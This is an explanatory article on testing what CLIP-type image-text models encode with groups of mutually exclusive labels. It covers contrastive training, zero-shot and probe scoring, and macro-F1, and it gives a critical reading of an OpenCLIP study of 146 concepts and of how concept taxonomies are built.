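# Testing what image-text models encode with groups of mutually exclusive concepts

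## How is an image-text model tested with a group of concepts?

An image-text model is a neural network trained on images paired with text, usually pictures from the web and the words beside them. The best-known family of these models began with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. A CLIP-type model can compare any picture with any phrase, and researchers use this to test which visual distinctions the model can make. They choose a concept group, which is a set of labels of one kind, such as ten colours or ten animals. They collect images and give each one a single correct label, called the reference label. Then they count how often the model matches an image to its reference label rather than to another label in the candidate set, which is the exact list of labels offered in that test.

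### Contrastive training

A CLIP-type model has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that defines an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Both encoders map into the same space, so one can compare an image with a text by the angle between their arrows. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

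Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text. This gives N matched pairings, in which the text came with the image, and N² − N unmatched ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step used 32,768 matched pairings and more than a billion unmatched ones. Training adjusts the image and text encoders together to raise the similarity of matched pairings and lower that of unmatched ones.

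Radford and colleagues first tried a harder task, predicting the words of the caption. A language model trained this way learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Replacing the baseline's task with matching whole captions to images made learning another four times more efficient.

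The quantity that training drives down is the contrastive loss. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, it is

$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]
$$

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the loss in this form in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, but with a general similarity measure instead of CLIP's cosine similarity. The term $s_{ii}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and its own text. The first fraction is that text's share among all N texts for image $i$, and the second is the image's share among all N images for text $i$. Both fractions are computed with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive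 and add up to 1. A fraction of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the contribution grows without limit as the fraction approaches 0. If every similarity in a batch of 32,768 pairs were the same, each fraction would be 1/32,768 and the loss would be about 10.4.

The remaining symbol, τ, is the temperature. Dividing by a small τ magnifies the differences between similarities before the softmax. CLIP learned its temperature during training, starting from 0.07. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 because training became unstable otherwise.

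An unmatched caption is one that came with a different image, so it may still describe the picture correctly. If a batch contains two photographs of dogs on beaches, the loss pushes each photograph away from the other's caption, even though both captions fit both pictures. The formula also contains no term for colours, animals or any other kind of concept. The encoders learn to represent red only as far as that helps match captions to pictures.

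### The zero-shot test

At test time, the labels of a concept group replace the captions in the batch. Researchers call the test zero-shot because the model gets no further training on these labels. For one image, the test works as follows.

1. The image encoder computes the embedding of the image.
2. The text encoder computes an embedding for each label in the candidate set, either from the bare word or from a phrase such as "a photo of a dog".
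3. The tester calculates the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each label embedding.
4. The label with the highest similarity counts as the model's prediction, and the tester compares it with the reference label.

The label embeddings do not depend on the image, so the text encoder needs to run only once for the whole set of images. The same similarities can also be used for search. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes fixing a text and ranking a collection of images by their similarity to it.

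Many reports give percentages as well as a winning label. These are calculated by multiplying the similarities by the model's scale 1/τ and applying the softmax across the candidate set. Suppose, as an invented example, that the only candidates are "red", "orange" and "pink", that an image's similarities to them are 0.26, 0.25 and 0.22, and that the scale is 100. The scaled scores are 26, 25 and 22. If red has a weight of 1, orange has a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and pink a weight of $e^{-4}$, or 0.018. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives about 72% for red, 27% for orange and 1% for pink.

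The 72% depends on the scale and the set of candidate labels, so it is not the probability that the thing in the picture is red. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the multiplier is about 14, and the same three similarities give 41%, 36% and 23%. Without orange on the list, red rises to 98%, although neither the image nor its similarity to "red" has changed. The ranking of the labels is the same at any positive scale, which is why most group tests score only the winning label.

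### The trained probe

There is another way to read the same image embedding. Researchers freeze the image encoder, gather images with reference labels, and fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the embedding. This is a trained probe. In its simplest, linear form it holds a list of weights $w_j$ and a single number $b_j$ for each label $j$ of the group, and it assigns to an image with embedding $z$ the probabilities

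$$
p_j = \frac{e^{w_j\cdot z+b_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{w_k\cdot z+b_k}}
$$

where K is the number of labels. Fitting changes the weights until the reference labels of the training images receive high probabilities. The set-up takes for granted that the labels divide up the images: Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, state the condition outright when they define their linear probe, for which each image belongs to exactly one of the classes.

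The zero-shot test has the same mathematical form. Radford and colleagues point out that its prediction step is a softmax classifier with the label embeddings as weights and every $b_j$ set to zero. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) accordingly treat both text labels and trained probes as linear readouts of an image embedding. The weights come from the text encoder in a zero-shot test, whereas a probe learns them from labelled images. If the text encoder gives the word "matte" an unhelpful embedding, the zero-shot score for textures will be lower, but a probe's score will be unaffected because the probe doesn't use the word.

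The two tests do not always use the same image features. For the versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a Vision Transformer, Radford and colleagues fitted their probes to the features from just before the final linear projection into the space that images and texts share. These probes can use information that the projection discards, so a gap between the two scores may not be due only to the text encoder.

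Unlike the zero-shot test, a probe needs separate images for training and testing. When an embedding has several hundred numbers, a classifier can separate a few hundred training images under almost any labelling, including a random one, so a high score on those images means little. Radford and colleagues also used a separate set of validation images to choose how strongly to penalise large weights. They then refitted the classifier on the training and validation images together and reported its score on the test images.

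Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, applied the method to five groups of concepts: colour, material, number, shape and size. They used CLEVR, a collection of synthetic scenes with simple objects. They fed each model an image and a question about it, extracted the hidden states (the numbers that pass between the model's layers), and trained one probe per group on 80% of the examples, keeping the other 20% for testing. Each probe was a small two-layer network, which can fit more complicated patterns than a linear probe. To guard against memorising, they also trained a control probe on randomly shuffled labels. They took the score as a sign that the model encodes the attribute only if the real probe clearly beat the control.

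### Accuracy, macro-F1 and chance

At the end of both kinds of test, every image has a predicted label and a reference label. A confusion matrix counts the images with each combination of the two. The invented example below has 100 images and three colours, with many more red things than pink ones.

| Reference label | Predicted red | Predicted orange | Predicted pink | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
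| red | 54 | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| orange | 12 | 18 | 0 | 30 |
| pink | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of images whose predicted label matches the reference label. These images lie on the diagonal of the table and number 54 + 18 + 2 = 74, so accuracy is 74%. Most pink images are mislabeled, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Recall is the share of a label's images that the test labels correctly. It is 90% for red, 60% for orange and 20% for pink. Precision is the share of a label's predictions that are correct. The test predicted pink only twice, both times correctly, so precision for pink is 100%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. It is 0.82 for red, 0.64 for orange and 0.33 for pink.

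Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these values over the labels, 0.60 in the example. Pink counts for as much as red in this average, although it has a sixth of the images. Cai and colleagues chose macro-F1 for this reason, as their concepts had unequal numbers of images (124 for dogs and 65 for ducks, for instance). The confusion matrix is still worth printing next to the average because it shows which wrong labels were assigned. In the example, the test labeled all twelve orange things that it missed as red.

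A score also needs to be compared with a baseline. Guessing evenly among K labels is right 1/K of the time, which is called the chance level. It is 33% for three labels and 10% for ten. When the labels have unequal numbers of images, another baseline worth checking is giving the most common label every time. In the invented set, answering "red" for every image gives an accuracy of 60%, but a macro-F1 of only 0.25, because orange and pink both have an F1 of zero.

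### Why the labels come in groups

If all the labels are instead put in a single list, several can be true of the same image. "Red", "bus" and "street" all describe a photograph of a red bus in a street, but only one can have the highest similarity, so whether the result counts as a success depends on which one someone chose as the reference label. A low score could mean that the model fails to tell red from orange, or only that the image is more similar to "bus" than to "red".

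Each group of concepts contains possible answers to one question, such as red, orange and pink for "which colour?" or bus, truck and van for "which vehicle?" The question has a single answer as long as no two labels in the group are true of the thing being asked about, a condition known as mutual exclusivity. Uselis and colleagues formalise this by describing an image as a row of values, such as red, bus and street, in which each position has its own list of possible values and its own softmax. Three lists of ten labels can then describe a thousand combinations. The researchers acknowledge that such a row omits some information, including which attribute belongs to which object. If a blue car stands beside the red bus, we need to specify which object's colour we are asking about.

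Separate scores also let researchers compare kinds of concept. Cai and colleagues sorted 146 concepts into 15 groups, from animals to emotions, and tested OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart of CLIP, on each group. Each group has eight to ten labels, so the chance level is between 10% and 12.5%, compared with 0.7% for a single list of all 146. For a group of two labels, the chance level would be 50%, so its raw accuracy could not be compared with the others without a correction.

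A zero-shot group test is a forced choice. It ranks the labels on the list but does not show whether any of them is present. If every similarity in the three-colour example were 0.10 lower, the image would match all the labels much less closely, but the result would still be 72%, 27% and 1%, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A photograph of a grey wall would still be given a colour from that list. Training does not set a threshold above which a label counts as present either, because adding the same amount to every similarity in a batch leaves the contrastive loss unchanged. Radford and colleagues observe that any developer can define a class for CLIP and will get some result.

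Radford and colleagues asked five people to sort 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds without first seeing examples, and let them answer "I don't know" when they were completely uncertain. Averaged over the breeds, the participants were right on 54% of all the photographs and on 70% of those for which they named a breed. CLIP scored 93.5% on the same photographs. It could not answer "I don't know", so its wrong answers were breed names, just like its correct ones.

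## What did a test of OpenCLIP with 146 concepts in 15 groups find?

Cai and colleagues used group tests to check the prediction that a model will represent a concept poorly if its training captions rarely mention it. This prediction comes from a mathematical theory of captioning, which takes up most of the paper. For each of 15 concept groups, they measured how well OpenCLIP sorted photographs by the group's labels. They also measured caption coverage, the share of training captions that mention a concept or a listed synonym. Groups with high coverage generally had F1 scores above 65%, while those with very low coverage scored below 40%.

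### The 15 groups

Twelve of the groups have ten labels, two have nine and one has eight, for a total of 146. The table lists some of the labels in each group.

| Group | Number of labels | Some of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10 | dog, cat, elephant, zebra, rabbit, duck |
| Clothing | 10 | shirt, dress, jacket, tie, hoodie, socks |
| Colours | 10 | red, orange, pink, brown, black, white |
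| Food | 10 | pizza, salad, cake, coffee, tea, noodles |
| Objects | 10 | chair, laptop, car, bottle, cup, backpack |
| Human roles | 10 | chef, teacher, engineer, pilot, police officer, lawyer |
| Scenes | 10 | beach, kitchen, street, park, office, playground |
| Vehicles | 10 | bus, truck, van, taxi, bicycle, scooter |
| Weather | 10 | rain, storm, overcast, fog, rainbow, moonlight |
| Textures | 10 | glossy, matte, smooth, silky, fuzzy, furry |
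| Viewpoint | 8 | close-up, wide shot, low angle, aerial, shallow-depth, long exposure |
| Emotions and mental states | 10 | tired, focused, proud, bored, confused, nervous |
| Post-processing | 9 | sepia, saturated, desaturated, color-filtered, over-sharpened, heavily edited |
| Traits judged by appearance | 10 | evil, criminal, pure, hero, cheater, deserving |
| Stereotypes | 9 | slacker, privileged, exotic look, gangster look, terrorist look, illegal look |

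Each group served as a separate candidate set. In the August 2025 version of the paper, Cai and colleagues wrote that they aimed to make the concepts within each group mutually exclusive. Some groupings help, intentionally or not. For example, "car" is in the object group, so the vehicle group doesn't force a choice between "car" and "taxi". In other groups, two labels can easily fit the same picture, such as "rain" and "storm", and in the October 2026 version the researchers state that labels "may overlap semantically".

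The viewpoint group also mixes different properties of a photo. "Low angle" describes where the camera was, "shallow-depth" how much of the scene is in focus, and "long exposure" how long the shutter stayed open.

### The photographs

To collect test images, the researchers searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for each concept name. They gathered up to 200 Creative Commons-licensed photographs per concept, then looked through them and removed those they considered unrelated to the concept. They used the concept name as the reference label for the remaining photographs.

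About 10,000 photographs remained after the review, spread very unevenly over the concepts. "Red" has the most, with 130, and "ghetto look" the fewest, with 13. Colours, objects and scenes have more than a thousand photographs each, while the ten traits have 220 in total and the nine stereotypes 153. A concept could have few photographs because the search found few or because the researchers rejected most of them. If they rejected most of the results for a term, the remaining photographs largely reflect their idea of what it looks like.

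According to the researchers, the review checked whether each photograph was related to its search term. A photograph can pass that check even if another label in the group fits it just as well. For example, if the search for "rain" returned a photograph of a thunderstorm and OpenCLIP labeled it "storm", the test would count that as an error.

The small samples make scores for single labels very imprecise. Suppose that OpenCLIP labels 4 of the 13 "ghetto look" photographs correctly. This number is invented, but it allows us to work out the uncertainty. The observed recall is $\hat p = 4/13$, or 31%. Wilson's formula, a standard way of calculating a confidence interval for a proportion, gives

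$$
\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}
$$

where $n$ is the number of photographs and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $n = 13$, the interval runs from about 13% to 58%. The lower end is close to guessing among nine labels, and at the upper end the model would be right more often than not. If OpenCLIP got 40 of 130 photographs right, recall would again be 31%, but the interval would shrink to between 23% and 39%.

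A group's average varies less between samples. If the true recall of every label were 30%, the average for the nine stereotype labels would fall within about 7 percentage points of that value in 95% of samples, and the average for the ten colours within about 3. These figures are only a guide because F1 also depends on precision. Sampling error of this size is too small to explain a gap between 40% and 65%, but it could reverse the order of two low-scoring groups such as traits and stereotypes. A larger sample would not help if the search tends to return the wrong kind of photograph for a concept.

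### The encoders and the scoring

The researchers tested two versions of OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, both trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Their image encoders are Vision Transformers, which cut a picture into square patches before processing it. The B stands for "base" and the L for "large", and the number is the patch width in pixels. A 224-by-224-pixel picture gives 49 patches in the first encoder and 256 in the second, so the larger model also divides the image more finely.

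The text encoder received only the concept names, without a surrounding phrase such as "a photo of a". Some of these names are ambiguous, since "tie" can mean a garment or a drawn match, and "orange" can mean a color or a fruit. The researchers scored each group by macro-F1, which gives every concept equal weight, so the F1 for "ghetto look" makes up a ninth of the stereotype score even though it is based on only 13 photographs.

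### Caption coverage

Cai and colleagues measured a concept's coverage as the percentage of LAION-400M captions that contain its name or one of the plausible synonyms they listed for it. They averaged these percentages within each group. The right-hand column below converts four of the averages into approximate numbers of captions, assuming the collection holds 400 million.

| Group | Average coverage of a concept | Captions per concept |
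|---|---|---|
| Colours | 2.16% | 8.6 million |
| Objects | 1.63% | 6.5 million |
| Post-processing | 0.0118% | 47,000 |
| Stereotypes | 0.0003% | 1,200 |

The average colour appears in roughly 7,000 times as many captions as the average stereotype. The researchers use coverage as a rough indicator of selection bias, their term for leaving some of an image's attributes out of its text. No group had a coverage of zero, so they concluded that the captions probably don't omit any group completely.

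The researchers found that coverage varies substantially within groups, so a group's average can hide large differences between concepts. They count a group as frequently captioned if its labels occur in more than 0.15% of captions on average. A group of ten labels would average 0.15% if one occurred in 1.5% of captions and the other nine in none.

The figures also depend on how the labels are worded. Few people would write "terrorist look" or "over-sharpened" beside a picture, even if they thought the description fitted. They are more likely to write "terrorist" or "too sharp", and such a caption adds to the coverage only if the list of synonyms includes those words. A word count can also include captions that use a word in another sense, such as "park" in directions on where to park.

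A concept can have low coverage because it rarely appears in images, even if captions usually mention it when it does. If zebras appear in 0.1% of images and captions name them nine times out of ten, their coverage is only 0.09%. If something grey appears in 60% of images and 1% of captions contain the word "gray", that word has eleven times the coverage of "zebra", but captions omit it for 98% of the images with something grey in them. For future work, Cai and colleagues suggest measuring coverage among the images in which a concept is present. That would require a reliable way to tell what is in each of the collection's 400 million images.

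### Scores and confusions

Cai and colleagues report that groups with an average coverage above 0.15% generally had a macro-F1 above 65%, while severely under-captioned groups had one below 40%. They do not say how low coverage must be to count as severe under-captioning. They give animals and objects as examples of good performance, say that performance declines sharply for traits and emotions, and describe the results for textures as poor. The pattern was the same for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14.

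A macro-F1 below 40% can still be well above the chance level of 10% to 12.5%. Suppose a hypothetical group has nine labels in three families of three, with the same number of photographs for each label. If a model always finds the right family and then guesses within it, precision and recall are both one third for every label, and macro-F1 is 33%. This score would fall into the lower band, even though the model narrowed nine options to three every time.

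The score can also fall below chance. For example, a model may give the same answer for every photograph because the embedding of one label lies close to images in general. In a balanced group of ten, that label would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, so its F1 would be 18%. The other nine labels would have an F1 of zero, which would make macro-F1 just under 2%. The image embeddings could still contain all the information needed to tell the ten concepts apart.

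Confusion matrices help distinguish these cases, and the researchers publish one per group for ViT-B/32. In the groups with high coverage, most predictions lie on the diagonal. In the groups with low coverage, many lie off it. The researchers call these errors systematic and attribute them to selection bias, but systematic errors could have several causes. If most of the errors for "silky" involved "smooth", both words would probably fit the photographs. If one column of the matrix contained most of the predictions, the first thing to check would be that label's embedding. Errors spread evenly over all the labels would be better evidence that the model cannot make the distinction.

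The groups differ in more than their coverage. Animals and objects are visible, so a Flickr search for one is likely to return clear examples. Traits and stereotypes are judgements about people, with far fewer photographs per label. Both encoders were trained on the same captions and tested on the same photographs and labels. Their similar results are evidence that a larger model does not remove the pattern, but they cannot show that the captions cause it.

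The published results cover only these two encoders, neither of which is new, and include no model trained on a different collection. A more informative test would use the same photographs and labels to compare two models of the same design, one trained on more detailed captions. If the gap between textures and animals were smaller for that model, there would be stronger evidence that captions contribute to it.

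### Emotions, traits and stereotypes

A mental state is harder to identify in a photograph than a zebra. A frown can accompany confusion, concentration or tiredness, and the emotion group has labels for all three. The researchers found each photograph by searching for a term, judged the photograph to be related to that term, and used the term as the reference label. The photographer may have known that the person was nervous about an exam, but the model receives only the picture. The emotion score therefore measures how often the model's answer matches the search term, which may not describe how the person felt.

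We can't judge whether that agreement is low without knowing how often people choose the reference label for the same photographs. A model that chose it for 38% of the emotion photographs would be nearly as good as people if they chose it for 45%, but far worse if they chose it for 90%. CLIP's developers collected human answers for their test on cat and dog breeds, but Cai and colleagues report none for their groups.

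For the traits, the correct answer is often unclear. A photograph does not show whether someone is a cheater unless it shows them cheating, and whether someone is "deserving" depends on what they would deserve and who is judging. The searches may also return pictures that illustrate the word without showing a person who has the trait, such as Halloween costumes for "evil" and statues or people dressed as Superman for "hero". A model could label such pictures correctly by recognising costumes and statues, without associating any ordinary face with evil or heroism.

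The researchers write that they included stereotypes only to assess whether models encode or reproduce biased associations, and that they do not endorse the terms. F1 is poorly suited to this purpose because all nine candidates are stereotypes or loaded descriptions, and the model must choose one of them. If a photograph of a man comes from the search for "gangster look" and the model chooses "terrorist look", the test counts an error and the F1 falls, even though the model has matched the man to a degrading stereotype. A model that assigned these labels mainly by skin colour could therefore have a low score because its answers did not match the search terms. A high score would also be a concern, because it would mean that the model's associations resemble those behind the labels.

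To test for biased associations, researchers would need portraits selected without using the stereotypes as search terms. They would give the model neutral descriptions alongside the loaded ones and compare how often it chose "terrorist look" for people of different ethnic groups. No answer would count as correct, and the result would be the difference between the rates.

### How the claims changed between versions

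Cai and colleagues first posted the paper on 15 April 2025. The OpenCLIP test is in the August version but not in the second and third versions, which are also from April. The paper then appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. In the NeurIPS abstract, they state that under "mild assumptions" the learned representations capture exactly the information in attributes that captions neither omit nor alter.

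In their conference slides, dated November 2025, Cai and colleagues say that coverage "strongly correlates" with F1 and call selection bias "a primary factor" in the quality of representations. They also draw the ethical conclusion that developers could "provably prevent" a model from encoding sensitive or stereotypical concepts by deliberately leaving them out of captions. The OpenCLIP test does not support a claim that strong. Its evidence on stereotypes consists of 153 photographs, and the example of the misidentified "gangster" shows that a model can have a low F1 and still stereotype strongly.

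Cai and colleagues are more cautious in the October 2026 version, warning that a low score does not show that an association is absent. They add that leaving an attribute out of captions does not guarantee that it won't influence later predictions, because a model may still be able to predict it from other attributes that correlate with it. For example, captions that never contain "gangster look" may still mention tattoos, hoodies and city streets. If an encoder learns to represent these, a later classifier could use them to reconstruct the stereotype, even if the encoder scored poorly on the zero-shot test with the words "gangster look".

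## How do researchers choose the groups, the labels and the images?

Cai and colleagues' 15 groups are one of many ways to divide up what a photograph can show. Researchers designing a test like theirs have to choose a question for each group and decide how specific its labels should be, how to word them and how many to offer. They also need images and have to confirm that the reference labels are right. The same model can score well or badly depending on these choices.

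### From the question to the reference label

Some questions, such as what the weather is like, concern the whole photograph, while others, such as what colour something is, concern one object or part of an object. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicted the colour, material, shape or activity of one object at a time, using only the part of the image that the object covers.

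The same animal can have the label "animal", "dog" or "dalmatian". *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (Eschner, Kramml and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people tend to form categories at a basic level between the abstract and the concrete, where one mental picture can stand for every member. For most people, "dog" is at this level. A group with "dog", "elephant" and "frog" tests coarse differences, while a group of ten dog breeds tests fine ones, but a report could call either group "animals". Some lists mix levels. The school subjects tested in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) include both mathematics and geometry, which is a branch of mathematics.

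A bare name can be ambiguous, so Wybitul and colleagues wrote "spring (season)" rather than "spring".

A longer list of candidates lowers the chance level and usually contains more answers that are nearly right. The groups in *Decoder-as-a-Probe* range from 10 materials to 1,313 object names. The paper studies a vision-language model that answers questions about images in words. The model was right 82.3% of the time in a test with four object names, but only 28.5% of the time on names outside those four. For colours, the figures were 90.0% and 72.1%. The tests used different labels, so the number of candidates may not explain the whole drop.

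Researchers can then start from a label and look for images of it, as Cai and colleagues did on Flickr, or start from a collection of images and ask which labels apply. Either way, someone or something has to supply the reference labels for the images, and where the groups' labels come from often determines who or what that is.

### Where the labels come from

Some image collections already include people's descriptions of individual objects. Pham, Kafle and colleagues (2021) built one such collection in *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild*, with 620 attributes and 260,895 objects in 72,274 photographs. They started with descriptions from Visual Genome, a set of about 100,000 annotated photographs, and kept attributes that occurred in more than 15 phrases. They then removed attributes that were ambiguous or hard to recognise and sorted the rest into types such as colour, material,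 shape, size, texture and action.

A description usually leaves out most of what is true of an object. If nobody called a bag shiny, the bag may be dull, or the annotator may not have thought its shine worth mentioning. Pham and colleagues therefore also collected negative labels. If an attribute had at least one positive example for a kind of object, such as "red" for cars, they made sure the pair had at least 50 annotations, positive or negative. A tester can then compare red cars with cars that are not red, so a model can't do well just by recognising the car.

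This gives natural images and labels for individual objects, but it takes a lot of work and still leaves large gaps. The average object has 3.56 annotations out of a possible 620. The labels are also unevenly distributed, with metal and wood making up 41.4% of the positive labels for materials. The types need editing before they can serve as candidate sets, because "wooden" overlaps with "wicker" and annotators often confuse white with beige.

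Taking labels from existing captions takes less work. For *Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models*, Schiappa, Claypoole and colleagues (2023) used a program to find adjectives and the nouns they describe in the captions of MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They dropped adjectives that call for more guesswork, such as "hungry", and sorted the visual ones, such as "red" and "young", by hand into ten categories. The paper's supplement lists all the categories, which range from two labels for gender to 29 for colour.

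The lists reflect how people write as well as what they see. The colours include both "gray" and "grey", and the shapes include both "triangle" and "triangular". "Dotted" is listed as a shape, but "spotted" is listed as a pattern. This matters less in the researchers' test, which compares an attribute with its antonym, as in "a small dog" and "a large dog". If both spellings were in one candidate set, a model could lose a point for choosing "grey" instead of "gray". The researchers also sorted COCO's objects into 19 categories. They put chairs and beds under furniture but gave benches a separate category, which could not be used for a forced choice because it has only one label.

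Half of the roughly 80,000 attribute comparisons concern colour, but the scores by category seem to rest on far fewer comparisons. Every colour score in the supplement is a multiple of 1/22, and every pattern score is either 0 or 100%, as one would expect if each colour score came from 22 comparisons and each pattern score from one. Schiappa and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks, an older type of image encoder, may be better at textures and patterns, and Transformers at colour and shape. Supporting that conclusion would take more examples, at least for patterns and colour.

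In *Understanding Multimodal Deep Neural Networks*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid picking concepts by hand, so they took the nouns and adjectives from Visual Genome's scene graphs, which split a description into objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The resulting 13,933 words cover far more than any hand-made list, but they are not sorted by the question they answer, and many, such as "dog" and "puppy", mean nearly the same thing.

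To shorten the list, they used CLIP to score every word against every image in a dataset and picked the word whose scores varied most between images. They then subtracted that word's direction from the image embeddings before picking the next. For an image embedding $v$ and a word embedding $w$, both of length 1, the step is

$$
v' = v-(v\cdot w)\,w
$$

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.26 to "dog" and 0.25 to "puppy", and the two words have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. After the method subtracts "dog", the image's score for "puppy" falls to 0.25 − 0.26 × 0.9 = 0.016, so the method is unlikely to pick "puppy" as well.

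After a second round of selection, Shang and colleagues used the remaining words as the inputs to a classifier. It identified 85% of food images correctly, compared with 77% when it used attributes that people had chosen. On hairstyles it reached 41%, compared with 21% for the attributes people chose and 25% for random words. The top words for hairstyles were "pile", "braid", "ponytail", "hijab" and "barber", which help to distinguish the images but are not answers to one question. The method also tends to drop words that CLIP scores about the same for every image, so a test built from the remaining words would leave out many of the distinctions that CLIP can't make.

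Researchers have the most control when they pick the concepts by hand. Wybitul and colleagues chose 105 concepts to compare text and image representations in Gemma 3 4B, a small model that accepts both. The categories include animals, seasons and tasks for language models; they report 13 categories but list 14. For each concept, they generated an image whose internal representation resembled that of the word, and asked GPT-5 what the image showed.

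The result depended heavily on whether the question named the group. When asked which season was in the image, GPT-5 recognised about 70% of the season images made from the model's first layer. When asked only what was in the image, it recognised almost none of them, but still recognised about 45% of the animal images. The researchers argue that guessing can't explain the higher figures because most of their categories have dozens or hundreds of possible answers, but this doesn't apply to seasons, where a guess would be right a quarter of the time.

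Such a list also depends on the designers' culture. The celebrations are Christmas, Halloween, Easter, birthdays, weddings and funerals, and the cities are New York, San Francisco, Paris, Rome and London. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a model represents Diwali or Lagos.

Language models can supply labels that are more specific than most people could write. The supplement to *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, describes a taxonomy of bird parts for 70 species. The researchers reduced 11 annotated parts to eight, for example by merging the left and right wings. They asked GPT-5 for visible features of each part, removed near-duplicates, and clustered the species separately for each part. The California gull is grouped with the herring gull and the western gull by body, but with the ivory gull by head.

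The clustering avoids asking a model to tell two species apart by heads that look the same. But each label applies to a whole species, and individual birds vary. One feature of the gull heads is a fine brown streaking that appears only in some seasons, and young gulls are often mottled brown all over. The researchers also filtered the features by a vision-language model's scores. As with Shang and colleagues' method, this favours concepts that such models already recognise.

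The five sources also differ in who or what decides whether a label fits an image.

| Study | Images | What decides whether a label fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Photographs from Visual Genome | Human annotators |
| Schiappa and colleagues | Photographs from MS COCO | The words of the caption writers |
| Shang and colleagues | Existing image-classification sets | CLIP |
| Wybitul and colleagues | Images generated to match a word's representation | GPT-5, with a smaller model grading its answers |
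| *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* | Photographs of birds | The species' group, with manual checks of a sample |

CLIP's own annotations would be useless as reference labels for a test of CLIP, because every mistake would count as correct. Another model's annotations would be better, but the two models might make the same mistakes if they had learned from similar captions.

### How 20 people described the same images

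A taxonomy isn't neutral, because different people may divide up the same images in different ways. Eschner and colleagues used an image generator to make 100 images, one for each of 100 occupations, and showed them to 20 students and staff from computing-related fields. The participants had about 45 minutes to note what the images had in common and how they differed, apart from the occupations themselves. They wrote their concepts in boxes on a screen and could connect them with lines.

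After merging labels with the same meaning, the researchers counted 343 concepts. About 60% of these came from only one participant, and none came from all 20. The most common were "male" (15 participants), "female" (14) and "headwear" (12). The participants agreed more on how to organise their concepts. Fourteen of them mainly built small clusters, typically with a heading such as "hair colour" in the middle and values such as "brown" around it. These clusters are effectively concept groups, although their contents differed between participants.

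Very different vocabularies can describe the same collection of images almost completely. For 19 of the 20 participants, every image matched at least one of their concepts, and each participant's concepts gave between 88% and 100% of the images a unique combination. The vocabularies could not be ranked using the images alone. Someone who designs 15 groups is choosing which differences count, and another designer could justify a different choice equally well.

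People disagreed much less about whether a given concept applied to a given image. The researchers asked 146 crowd workers to judge all 34,300 combinations of concept and image, with at least three workers for each. Only 1.4% needed a tie-breaking vote. The rate is low partly because most concepts are obviously absent from most images, but it still suggests that people mostly agree on these judgements.

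Eschner and colleagues then checked whether the similarities from a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, tracked these assignments. For each concept, they used the Mann–Whitney test, which measures how consistently one set ranks above another, to compare the images that had the concept with those that did not. To pass, a concept needed an effect size of at least 0.3. For the median participant, 20.3% of concepts passed (range 4.7% to 61.5%). Of the 24 concepts that at least five people had used, 15 passed.

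The threshold is much harder to reach for rare concepts. If a concept applies to $n$ of $N$ images and CLIP ranks all of them above all the others, the effect size is

$$
r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{3n(N-n)}{N(N+1)}}
$$

For a concept that applies to three of 100 images, this is 0.294. Such a concept fails even if CLIP ranks the images perfectly. Many of the less popular concepts described something in a single image, such as a walkie-talkie, and 11 of the 343 applied to no image at all. A concept that applies to half the images passes if a matching image ranks above a non-matching one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The median of 20.3% is therefore a poor measure of how many of people's concepts CLIP can represent. This problem probably affects the result for the popular concepts less, although a concept can be popular with participants and still apply to few images.

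The study still shows how much the choice of concepts can matter. A tester who used only the popular concepts would have reported that CLIP tracked 62.5% of them. With a typical participant's list, the figure would have been about 20% for the same model and images. The participants all came from similar fields, so a more varied group might have disagreed even more.

### Images found by searching for the label

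Test images found by text search end up more typical of a label than the things it applies to in general, because the search finds photographs that someone has tagged or described with the search word. People are more likely to tag a photograph "red" if it shows a red door that fills the frame than if it shows a bathroom with a red toothbrush. A search for "zebra" is more likely to return a whole animal on open grassland than a striped flank behind a bush. If the researchers then remove photographs that seem unrelated to the word, they will also remove some of the remaining difficult cases.

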